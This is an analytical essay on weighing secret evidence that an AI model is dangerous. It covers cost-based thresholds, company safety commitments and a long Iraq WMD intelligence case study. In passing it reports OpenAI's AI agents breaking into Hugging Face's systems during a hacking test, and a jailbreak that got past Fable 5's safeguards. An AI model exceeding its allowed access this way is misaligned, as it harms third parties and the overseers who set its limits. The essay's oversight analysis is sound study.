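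If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8 percent, but it rises to 1/3, or 33 percent, if a miss is twice as bad.

| Evidence | Chance of danger | Act if a miss costs 20 times as much? (line: 4.8%) | Act if a miss costs twice as much? (line: 33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive | 15.5% | Yes | No |
| Two independent positives | 62% | Yes | Yes |
| One positive and a copy of it | 15.5% | Yes | No |
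| One positive revealed out of ten tests | 3% | No | No |

A policy can therefore be right even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose the government restricts every model that fails a single test. It wrongly restricts 98 of 116 models and misses two dangerous ones. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 20, these errors do 138 units of harm, while ignoring the test would miss all 20 dangerous models and do 400. If a miss does only 2 units of harm, the same policy does 102 and ignoring the test does 40, so the government should not restrict the models.

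It could do better in both cases by running a second independent test on the flagged models and restricting only those that fail again. On average, this catches 16.2 of the 20 dangerous models and wrongly restricts 9.8 harmless ones. The total loss drops to about 86 if a miss counts as much as 20 wrongful restrictions, and to about 17 if it counts as much as 2. This assumes that the second test is cheap and that nothing terrible happens in the meantime, which is roughly true of a short pause to repeat the test.

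An outsider can also use the line to judge a secret alarm. Yang and Chen do not know how many versions a company tried in private, so they ask how many it could have tried before the evidence no longer supported its claim. In the invented example, with a line of 4.8 percent, a single announced positive justifies action only if the government ran no more than four independent tests. With five, the chance of danger falls just below the line. An outsider who can't see any results can therefore ask how many tests the government ran, and the government can answer without revealing what the tests contain.

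The cost rule isn't specific to AI. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies it to whether a donated kidney should stay in the usual order of offers to patients. In the paper's main results, a miss counts as half as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is two-thirds.

The rule's weak point is its cost estimates. Nobody knows what a missed AI catastrophe would cost, so whoever chooses the figure can justify almost anything. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a 0.1 percent probability of danger. The 2 percent base rate already exceeds that, so under the rule the government should restrict every model without testing it. Officials should therefore commit to a cost ratio, or at least a rough range, before they know which company it will hurt. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that current AI thresholds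 describe intolerable outcomes but lack robust ways to measure them. It proposes combining evidence in Bayesian networks, which are maps of linked probabilities, and adds that someone must also specify which action a given probability should trigger.

### Five things to decide beforehand

The probability of danger needed to justify a response depends on the response. Suppose that missing a real danger does twice as much harm as a needless long ban. If a needless two-day pause does a tenth as much harm as the ban, and a pause prevents the same harm as a ban while it lasts, the threshold for pausing is 0.1/2.1, or about 4.8 percent. Evidence too weak for a ban can thus be strong enough for a pause. This is the main argument for graded responses, such as closer monitoring at a low probability, restricted access at a higher one and withdrawal only at a very high one. The argument against them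 is that a mild step may not stop the harm. Monitoring won't bring back stolen model weights, for example. Officials may also take mild steps too readily because each seems to do little harm, and a restriction that they can lift in a day may already have driven customers to a rival.

If a restriction expires automatically, officials who want to keep it have to review the evidence again, including anything new. Expiry suits AI especially well when the threshold is relative, because a dangerous capability that was new in June may be available from several other developers by December. But a restriction can also lapse while the danger is still real, because officials were busy or a committee couldn't agree, and an attacker who knows the expiry date can wait for it. Renewal can become a formality unless officials have to give fresh reasons each time.

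Written reasons tie officials to one claim, instead of the several they made in June. Officials can write a full version and publish a redacted one to address the usual objection that reasons reveal secrets and take time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) follows this approach for the Risk Reports that the company publishes every three to six months. Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction and to try to justify each one briefly, though it warns that many justifications will be "very high-level". A harder problem to solve is that cautious lawyers can draft reasons so broad that no test could contradict them.

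Pre-registration, which means listing all tests before anyone runs them, counters selective disclosure. If a developer reports one result, a reader who knows there were ten tests can ask about the other nine. Kaur notes that medicine came to require pre-registered trials after disasters such as thalidomide. For AI, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether a test's developers published a verifiable plan before building the test. Public registration would spoil some tests for dangerous abilities, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, also accepts a plan shared with a credible third party.

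By contrast, Anthropic dropped prespecified evaluations from its policy in October 2024. It argued that predefined tests could miss emerging risks or set the bar too low, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. That is a good argument against fixing the list of tests a year ahead, but a much weaker one against registering each test on the morning somebody runs it, along with a promise to record the result.

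The last thing to settle is what result would cancel the trigger. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. Without such a statement, an official can treat every new result as confirmation. The cancelling result also has to be reasonably strong evidence. In the invented example, one negative from a second independent test exactly undoes one positive and returns the chance to 2 percent. Ordinary benchmarks are often far weaker. Kaur considers a set of 520 prompts to which a model gives no harmful answer. If the test is meant to distinguish a harm rate of 1 percent from one of 0.5 percent, this result divides the odds of the higher rate by almost 14. If the rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, it multiplies those odds by 0.77, which is next to no evidence, and dividing them by ten would take about 4,600 clean answers. Promising to lift a ban after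 520 clean answers would therefore be reckless unless the failure in question is a common one.

### What companies have promised

Many AI companies have already written triggers for themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls them if-then commitments: if a model reaches a predefined level of dangerous ability, the developer takes a specified step. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, the developer adds security and monitors how the model is used. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), these commitments are attractive because people who disagree about whether a danger is close can still agree on what to do if it arrives.

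Most of these commitments apply two thresholds in turn, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes. The first is for what the model could do without extra safeguards, and the second is for whether it is safe enough with them. This distinction would have helped in June, when officials and Anthropic argued about Mythos's abilities and Fable 5's safeguards as if they were one question.

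METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found capability thresholds in nine of them, conditions for halting release in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve such policies and concluded that vague commitments made it hard to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept them. In that assessment, a company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would score 54 percent, three times the median.

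OpenAI's policy sets a trigger at a "Critical" level of hacking ability, which a model reaches if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached that level. "Cannot rule out" is a low bar, which makes sense if a miss would do far more harm than a false alarm. In keeping with that low bar, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and monitored the rest more closely.

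OpenAI was also dealing with an incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training, a longer hold on its largest planned run, and a review that let work resume piece by piece. OpenAI also set up a much faster trigger, and specified in advance what sets it off, what happens next and what cancels it. If its monitoring system reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the report is false.

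Further tests of Astra confirmed the first finding. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of writing exploits, but OpenAI worried that it might have seen the flaws during training. The company therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra far outperformed its predecessor on this test and exploited two previously unknown flaws. The new test was a better check than repeating the first, because it removed an error that both runs would have shared. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and released Astra with stronger protections on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

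OpenAI used a graded response, explained it in public and reversed it in stages. But its announcement on 7 August did not list the remaining tests or specify a result that would have cleared Astra. OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided when its new safeguards were good enough. The alarm turned out to be correct by OpenAI's own definition, so the episode provides little evidence of how the company would have handled a false alarm.

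### Gaming and lateness

Anthropic has moved away from precise triggers with automatic consequences. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with more flexible responses. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Staff knew that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds could force the company to pause while competitors carried on. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. He also warns that people who find a required safeguard unreasonable will follow its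 wording but ignore its purpose.

His account of the pressure is valuable because companies rarely admit to it, even if he was also arguing for a change he wanted. It implies that a harsh automatic response can increase misses by making people reluctant to sound the alarm. The critic Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. Both have a point, because a milder response lets Anthropic be more candid about crossing a line but also means that the alarm leads to less action. When the company announced in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which it can declare based on expectation alone, its policy required it to delay development only in limited cases, such as when it was clearly ahead of its competitors or when all of them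 could make a strong case that they had contained the risk.

Anthropic also revised the wording of that threshold in April and again in July, and admits that it has "proven difficult to operationalize". The July version made the threshold harder to cross by excluding cases where AI speeds up research but overall progress stays level because other factors slow it down. Anthropic announced four months later that it had crossed the threshold anyway, so the revision hardly looks like an attempt to avoid crossing it. Still, a company that can change its threshold twice in a year needs to keep a public record of the changes, as Anthropic does.

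Precise triggers can also fire too late. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, acknowledges that developers can't run evaluations constantly, so a model may cross a threshold between tests. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release is not enough, because a model can be dangerous while it is still inside the company. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing.

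Karnofsky doubts that any single threshold would trigger a response at the right time. Anthropic tightened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its models helping with certain weapons was low. Nine months later, despite considerable effort, including a randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone", where a drastic step would mostly look like raising a false alarm.

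An earlier, milder tier is a partial answer. Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" to spot less extreme risks sooner (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025, updated April 2026). Earlier tiers will produce more false alarms, so they are worth having only if responding to them takes little effort. Somebody also has to define the next tier before a model reaches it. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to do this, calling it needlessly complex, but the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to define at least one risk tier that their model has not reached.

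## How to trace a secret claim to its sources, with Iraq's weapons as the example

Even when officials have agreed on a threshold and a response in advance, someone still has to work out how strong the secret evidence is. The best-documented failure to do so is the US intelligence agencies' October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. The Estimate concluded that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had between 100 and 500 metric tons of chemical agent, and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the official search team, found no biological weapons, only a few dozen chemical munitions made before 1991, and no sign that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear programme after 1991.

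Two inquiries with access to classified files traced these claims to their sources. Their reports are the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) and the Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), usually called the Robb–Silberman report after the commission's chairmen. Both found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, but the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* notes that the commission did not examine how policymakers used the intelligence.

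The agencies put the estimate together in about three weeks, after senators asked for it in September. According to the Senate committee, the drafters started from the wording of older papers, held a single all-day meeting with analysts and skipped the usual review by outside experts. A senior official said those experts would only have been an "amen chorus". They may have reached the same conclusion, but they might still have asked how many sources supported it.

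### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001, US agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a high-strength aluminium alloy. They obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad and began to argue about what the tubes were for.

The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought the tubes were for gas centrifuges. A centrifuge spins uranium gas inside a tube called a rotor. The heavier atoms move outwards, so engineers can draw off gas richer in the lighter atoms that a bomb needs. The Energy Department, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were casings for the Nasser 81, an 81-millimetre artillery rocket that Iraq already made. The commission examined the technical evidence for each view.

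| Evidence | Centrifuge reading | Rocket reading |
|---|---|---|
| The alloy | Suggests a nuclear use | Iraq had declared in 1996 that it used this alloy in its rockets, and 14 countries had made rockets from it |
| Length, width and wall thickness | Similar to two old centrifuge designs | Identical to the tubes in Iraq's own rockets |
| Tight manufacturing tolerances | Too exacting for rockets | Looser than those of Iraq's earlier centrifuges, and inexperienced engineers who copy a design often ask for too much precision |
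| Price of up to $17.50 per tube | High, so the purchase was a priority | A US manufacturer quoted $19.27, even without the tight tolerances |
| Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets | A cover story | True |

The tubes' dimensions should have counted most. They exactly matched those of Iraq's rockets, which would have been a strange coincidence if Iraq had wanted the tubes for centrifuges. The tubes were also poorly suited to centrifuges. Tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory showed that centrifuges made from them could enrich uranium, but Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 of them to make one bomb a year. A prototype that Iraq had built with German help before 1991 could do four to five times as much work as one of these centrifuges.

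The National Ground Intelligence Center, the army's experts on conventional weapons, reassured the CIA by advising that the tubes would make poor rocket casings. But the centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81 rocket, even though the Energy Department had circulated them a year earlier. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency rejected the suggestion in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

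The rocket explanation also left questions unanswered. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had accepted rougher, domestically made tubes for the same rockets shortly before the war, so it is unclear why Iraq was still trying to buy such precise ones abroad. The group's best explanation was that engineers who feared their boss had tightened the specifications to look effective. Every agency, including the Energy Department, agreed that the tubes *could* work in a centrifuge. When the CIA told senior officials about the dispute, it also told them about this agreement, which made the dispute sound smaller than it was.

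The estimate recorded that the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the view that Iraq's aluminium tubes were meant for centrifuges. The CIA, the DIA, the NSA and the agency that analyses satellite images accepted it. The estimate described it as the view of "most agencies", which gave the Energy Department's nuclear experts the same weight as the NSA's specialists in intercepted messages.

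The agencies' agreement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme was also weaker than it looked. The CIA and the DIA told the commission that they would not have reached this conclusion without the tubes. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but reached the same conclusion from other evidence, such as attempts to buy magnets and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The commission found that this other evidence was not persuasive by itself. Only the State Department's bureau dissented on both the tubes and the conclusion, so a reader who counted votes without comparing the agencies' reasons would have missed that the main argument had failed to convince the nuclear experts.

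### Curveball

The claim about biological weapons rested mostly on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He said that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile factories and that he had worked on the project. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the DIA branch that handles human sources. The branch sent out almost 100 reports based on those results between January 2000 and September 2001. The foreign service did not let American officers question him until March 2004, a year after the invasion.

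Over two years, the agencies stated the claim with increasing certainty. In December 2000, they attributed it to a single source and said they could not confirm it. In October 2001, the CIA's weapons analysis centre wrote that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three biological agents. In September 2002, CIA director George Tenet told senators that "we know" Iraq had mobile production units. A month later, the estimate expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons.

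The estimate attributed its claim about the mobile factories to multiple sources. There were four, and the three besides Curveball had supplied one report each. The DIA had already issued a notice that one of the three, a defector put forward by an Iraqi exile group, was a fabricator. But it never recalled his report, which was back in use two months later and ended up in both the estimate and Secretary of State Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003. Another of the three recanted after the war.

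Warnings about Curveball started early. According to the commission, an American met him in May 2000 to check whether he had been exposed to a germ agent, as he claimed. Curveball was badly hung over. He also spoke excellent English, although the foreign service had said he spoke none, as one of its reasons for not letting the Americans meet him. In 2001, satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the mobile factories used to enter and leave their site. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. In April 2002, a second foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what he said, but that some of his behaviour was "typical of individuals we would normally assess as fabricators".

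That autumn, a CIA division chief had lunch with a representative of the service handling Curveball. According to the division chief, the representative said that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be making things up, and that the service would deny this if asked officially. In December, one of the division chief's subordinates argued at a heated meeting that the CIA should not rely on Curveball. An analyst from the weapons centre replied that Curveball's information was detailed, technically accurate and backed by another source, and the analyst won the argument.

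Powell heard none of this before his speech. The division chief says he warned Tenet and Tenet's deputy, John McLaughlin. McLaughlin does not remember such a warning, and Tenet denies there was one. The commission was confident that the doubts had reached McLaughlin in some form, but found that they became milder as people wrote them down and passed them up the agency.

The people involved assumed that someone else was checking. Defense HUMINT saw itself as a "conduit" and left the analysts to judge whether Curveball was reliable. The analysts could judge whether his story was plausible and consistent, but they had no access to him. The CIA officers who doubted him did not know how much depended on him. The division chief thought the lunch conversation was "no big deal" because he assumed there were other good sources. In the estimate, "credible" apparently meant only that Curveball's account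 was technically plausible, but most readers would have taken it to mean that he was trustworthy.

Some of the corroboration was also weaker than it sounded. It confirmed that places he described existed, but not that anyone made weapons there, and he could have learned about the places by visiting them or from public sources. Postwar investigators found that he had lost his job in 1995 and was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have seen an accident kill 12 workers. The CIA suspects that he invented the story to get asylum.

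### Assumptions, layers and silence

The Senate committee concluded that the estimate had presented analysts' judgments as facts. The few caveats did little to correct this. On page 13, after the estimate had twice stated that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, the agencies admitted that they knew even less about the programme than before the 1991 Gulf War. In another caveat, they warned that they were probably seeing only part of Iraq's weapons effort, which implied that any error would be an underestimate. The agencies also published an unclassified version, and when they brought the two texts into line, phrases such as "we assess" dropped out of the main judgments.

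The commission also found layering, the loss of caveats from one judgment to the next, in the work on chemical weapons. The claim that Iraq had restarted chemical weapons production relied heavily on satellite images of a type of tanker truck at ammunition depots. Analysts inferred that the trucks were moving chemical weapons, that so many trucks meant the army already had the weapons, and that Iraq must therefore have made more in the past year. If each inference had an 80 percent chance of being right, assuming the earlier ones were right, the chance that all three were right would be about 51 percent. The first inference was wrong, and the trucks were probably doing ordinary maintenance and supply work.

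The apparent rise in truck traffic may not have been real either. In March 2002, the United States began photographing suspected weapons sites much more often and added depots that it had rarely photographed before. Many analysts did not know this and took the additional sightings as a sign that activity had increased.

Layering also carried errors from one type of weapon to another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq didn't have much of a chemical weapons programme. Curveball's fabricated reports about germ weapons changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding germ weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. The reports therefore supported two of the estimate's main claims.

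Analysts also took missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things. The CIA argued in a memorandum that years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors showed how well Iraq had hidden its mobile factories. But a search that finds nothing can never make the factories more likely to exist. Suppose analysts are 90 percent sure the factories exist, and a search would have a one in five chance of finding them. If the search finds nothing, their confidence should fall to 88 percent. After ten independent searches that find nothing, it should be about 49 percent. The fall would be smaller if every search failed because of the same hiding place.

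The CIA's daily briefings for the president and other senior officials were even more misleading. The commission found them more alarmist and less nuanced than the estimate. They had attention-grabbing headlines and left little room for doubts. They often repeated a claim from the same source, which made it look as if new evidence kept arriving. When an official asked a follow-up question, the answer usually went out as another briefing item, which could make the topic look more urgent to everyone else. The Senate committee could not check this because the White House refused to give it the president's briefings.

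### Overcorrecting for 1991

Before the Gulf War, the agencies had made the opposite mistake of underestimating Iraq's weapons. In November 1990, they judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the war, they discovered that it had been trying several ways to enrich uranium and had come much closer to a bomb than almost anyone expected. They had also estimated that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, but Iraq later admitted to more than 30,000.

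After the surprise of 1991, analysts were determined not to be fooled again, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 made them more so. They had good reason to assign a higher prior probability, in the terms of Bayes' rule, to Iraq having hidden weapons, but the surprise did not make an aluminium tube or an unvetted defector better evidence. Analysts raised the prior and also accepted weaker evidence, so they in effect counted the lesson of 1991 twice.

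They also reversed the burden of proof. CIA nuclear analysts told the commission that only specific information from a very well-placed, reliable human source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. That standard was almost impossible to meet, because only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to halt nuclear work and destroy weapons.

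The expectation of war encouraged analysts to assume the worst, because American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had. Assuming the worst is sensible when deciding whether soldiers need gas masks, but not when deciding whether to invade, and the estimate did not disclose that analysts had done so. Ellen Laipson, vice chair of the National Intelligence Council until 2002, writes in the Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation* that analysts see warning as their core mission and are rarely discouraged from imagining the worst. Speculating that things may be better than they look, she adds, goes against their training.

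An AI evaluator who has recently cleared a dangerous model will be similarly inclined to expect danger. A reviewer can check for this by asking what probability the evaluator gave the danger before seeing the new evidence, and how much the evidence changed it. If the probability was already 80 percent, the alarm rests mainly on past experience, and the public should know that.

The commission argues that an estimate based openly on Iraq's record would still have been wrong, but far more defensible. So tracing the sources in 2002 would have shown officials how little recent evidence they had, though probably not that the weapons did not exist.

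### Tracing a claim about AI

A reviewer of a secret AI finding can begin by listing the claims the conclusion depends on and writing down where each one first came from. The reviewer can then count the independent sources, since many reports may repeat the same observation. For example, other companies reportedly called officials about Fable 5 in June, but their calls supported Amazon's finding only if they had found their own ways around the safeguards.

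A staff survey can mislead in the same way. Suppose 200 engineers at an AI company say they work twice as fast with its models. If none of them timed their work and all of them saw the same optimistic chart at a company meeting, the survey is much weaker evidence than 200 separate measurements. Records of how long comparable tasks took before and after the engineers started using the models would be a separate source.

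Next, the reviewer should find out who has examined the raw data. For a jailbreak, the raw data includes the full prompts and replies, the model's settings and any code it wrote. Katie Moussouris, the outside expert on the Fable 5 case, read Amazon's report, but a report includes only what its writers selected from the data.

The claim that Iraq had agreed to buy uranium from Niger shows what can go wrong when nobody checks the documents behind a claim. Copies of documents about the supposed deal reached the US embassy in Rome in October 2002, but analysts at the CIA's weapons centre did not get them until months later. The documents had misspelled words, forged signatures and the wrong titles for officials, and mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. By the time the CIA recognised them as forgeries, President Bush had already referred to Iraq's search for African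 uranium in his State of the Union address.

The raw data can also reveal what somebody left out. One Iraqi defector claimed that Iraq had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. Analysts recognised this as absurd but kept his more plausible claims and used some of them in the estimate. Similarly, if a red team (a group assigned to find a system's weaknesses) reports ten exploits and six turn out to be nonsense, a reviewer should trust the other four less, but will not know to do so if the summary mentions only those four.

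Reviewers have to ask explicitly for evidence that contradicts a claim. By October 2003, the Senate committee had received 19 volumes of assessments and source reports on Iraq. That month, its staff asked the agencies for any intelligence that contradicted their conclusions. The agencies replied in early November that they were working on it and had found six more volumes of supporting material. The contradictory evidence arrived later that month.

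With AI, the negative results include failed attempts at the jailbreak, runs that the testers discarded and tests of rival models. The reviewer should also ask whether the amount of monitoring has changed. If a company doubles the share of its models' activity that it monitors, it may report twice as many incidents even though the models behave exactly as before. In Iraq, extra satellite photographs similarly seemed to show extra trucks. Incidents per thousand monitored tasks would be a fairer measure, provided the company still monitors the same kinds of task.

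A reviewer can separate observations from inferences mostly by rewriting the finding. For example, "the model can shut down a hospital" is an inference from the observation that "the model wrote code that crashed a test server", and the reviewer can ask about each step between the two. In the staff survey, the observation is that engineers say they work faster, which doesn't by itself show that the company's research as a whole has sped up.

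The word "could" needs particular care. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level, meaning that its tests had left that possibility open. An official who reported that Astra *had* reached the level would have gone beyond the evidence at the time.

The reviewer should then read any dissents for their reasons, check who has the relevant expertise, and compare the reasons of those who agree. One evaluator might call a model dangerous because of its biology results and dismiss its hacking results, while another does the reverse. They would appear to support each other even though each rejected the other's evidence, as happened with the tubes. If a company has recorded no dissents, the reviewer can ask the people who ran the tests whether they would sign the summary.

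Finally, someone should check whether any of the evidence has been withdrawn. In 2005, the intelligence agencies still had no electronic way to see which papers relied on which source, so they could not easily correct papers that used a bad one. An AI developer has the same problem if it discovers a fault in its scoring software after several risk reports have cited the scores.

A reviewer with access can ask most of these questions in a day or two. Outsiders can ask for a few facts that reveal little, such as the number of independent origins and whether anyone beyond the original team has seen the raw data. Sometimes disclosing even the number of origins might endanger an informant, and then a cleared reviewer has to count them.

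Tracing a claim to its sources can also lead officials to miss a real danger. The first sign often comes from a single source, and officials who demand a second before acting may wait too long. A claim with only one source may still justify a short pause while someone looks for another.

### The rules that followed, and whether they helped

The agencies had made some improvements by the time the commission reported in March 2005. The CIA had begun to describe its sources more fully, and agencies that supplied sources for a National Intelligence Estimate had to verify the sources' reliability. The Defense HUMINT Service had begun to reissue a fabricator's reports with a warning.

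A 2004 law also required someone to ensure that intelligence reports met proper analytic standards. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) set out these standards in 2007 in Intelligence Community Directive 203, and the director approved revised versions in 2015 and 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. The 2015 version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, distinguish information from assumptions and judgments, assess plausible alternatives, and explain how a judgment has changed since earlier reports. Analysts who suspect bias or politicization can confidentially raise their concerns with an ombuds.

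The directive also assigns percentage ranges to words of probability, such as 55 to 80 percent for "likely" and 5 to 20 percent for "very unlikely". Analysts must keep likelihood separate from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst might think it likely that a model can write a working computer worm but have little confidence in that judgment because only one team has tried. The directive does not define its confidence levels, so two agencies may mean different things by "high confidence".

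A companion directive, ODNI's *ICD 206*, requires a numbered note whenever a judgment depends on a source. These notes alone would not have exposed Curveball, because notes to a hundred of his reports could have looked like a hundred pieces of evidence. The source summary statement is more useful, because in it analysts assess the evidence as a whole and explain which sources matter most. In 2002, analysts writing an honest summary would have had to disclose that the claim about mobile factories came mainly from one defector whom American officers had not been able to question.

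The November 2007 estimate on Iran was an early and prominent test of the new approach. It explained its terms for probability and confidence, and included a table comparing its judgments with those of 2005. It expressed high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003, but only moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted it by mid-2007. The main judgments also stated that the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the entire programme.

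The estimate seems to have been broadly right. In 2015, the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb before the end of 2003, and that some activities continued afterwards. But the estimate's opening sentence misled many readers. It said Iran had halted its "nuclear weapons program", and only a footnote explained that this term excluded Iran's declared uranium enrichment work, which many experts considered the hardest part of making a bomb. Mike McConnell, then the director of national intelligence, told senators a few months later that he would have worded it differently.

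One estimate cannot show that the standards made analysis more accurate, because the agencies may have had better sources on Iran or been more careful after the embarrassment of Iraq. ODNI requires regular reviews of intelligence reports against the standards, but most of the nine standards for analysts' work concern how analysts reason and explain themselves, so a report can do well on them and still be wrong. Better rules may also not be enough. The Senate committee found that the agencies already had formal ways to challenge assumptions in 2002 and did not use them. Long after the claims in the Iraq estimate began to be discredited, one of its main drafters told the commission that he would still give it an "A".

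A more immediate problem for AI is that the standards apply only to the intelligence agencies, not to the AI companies or the Commerce Department, which ordered the shutdown in June. The standards cover the NSA's intelligence analysis, but it is unclear whether that includes a finding that a model has crossed a classified benchmark. Any of these organizations could still write a source summary for its own findings, and one paragraph would have been enough for Amazon's report on Fable 5.

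## Checking whether pressure or self-interest shaped the judgment

Weak sources only partly explain what went wrong over Iraq. Someone checking a secret finding also has to ask whether anybody wanted a particular answer, and whether that changed the finding itself or only how officials presented it.

### Forms of politicization and the traces they leave

Joshua Rovner, a scholar of intelligence, distinguishes direct from indirect politicization in an essay for FPRI, a US foreign policy think tank. Direct politicization means bullying analysts into a conclusion, while indirect politicization means signalling which conclusion would be welcome and what will happen to people who do or don't supply it. Analysts can also slant their work to suit their own policy preferences. A reviewer may meet at least five kinds of behaviour, each of which leaves a different trace in the files.

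| Form | What happens | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Direct orders | An official tells analysts what to conclude or delete | An email or minute, or a draft that changes although no new evidence arrived |
| Appointments and removals | Leaders promote people who agree and move people who don't | Transfers soon after a dissent |
| Repeated questioning | Officials keep sending back the same unwelcome answer | A log of requests that all push in one direction |
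| Selective publication | Officials release the alarming (or reassuring) parts and drop the caveats | Differences between the secret and public versions |
| Anticipation | Analysts guess what their superiors want | Stricter checks on unwelcome evidence than on welcome evidence |

Direct orders are easy to prove if somebody wrote them down, but careful officials give them aloud. Pressure is hardest to prove when analysts anticipate what their superiors want, because nobody has to ask for anything. An analyst acting in good faith may still check an unwelcome report three times and a welcome one once. A reviewer can look for this by comparing how much checking a few reports of each kind received.

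People disagree about whether repeated questioning by officials politicizes intelligence. Rovner counts it as indirect politicization in the case of Iraq, because some analysts suspected that officials were seeking answers that matched their beliefs. The Robb–Silberman commission told President Bush that officials should question every important assessment sharply and make the agencies explain how they reached it and what else might be true. It wrote that this "is not 'politicization'" and considered such questions legitimate even from officials who ask because they dislike the conclusion.

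The commission is right about any single question, and a few hard questions about Curveball in 2002 would have done a lot of good. The harm comes from questioning only one kind of answer. Suppose a test gives a false alarm on 10 percent of harmless models, and an official who wants an alarm asks for another run after every negative result, up to five runs in all. If the runs are independent, the chance of a false alarm rises from 10 to 41 percent, even though each request sounds reasonable. A company can do the reverse by rerunning the test after every positive result. If the test catches 90 percent of dangerous models, a company with a dangerous model has a 41 percent chance of getting at least one negative within five runs. The remedy is to record who asked for each run and to count every run.

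### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and several weeks later it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets were building a dangerous lead in missiles. According to RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021), this "missile gap" influenced the very close presidential election of 1960 and helped set the pattern of the nuclear arms race.

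The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) lists the intelligence agencies' forecasts. In December 1957, they jointly estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960, they predicted 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961, and they had barely changed this by that year's presidential election. In September 1961, they put the number at 10 to 25, which they later decided was still somewhat high. The encyclopedia article *Missile gap* gives the true number as four. It also says that the columnist Joseph Alsop, citing "classified intelligence", wrote in 1959 that the Soviet Union might have 1,500 missiles by 1963.

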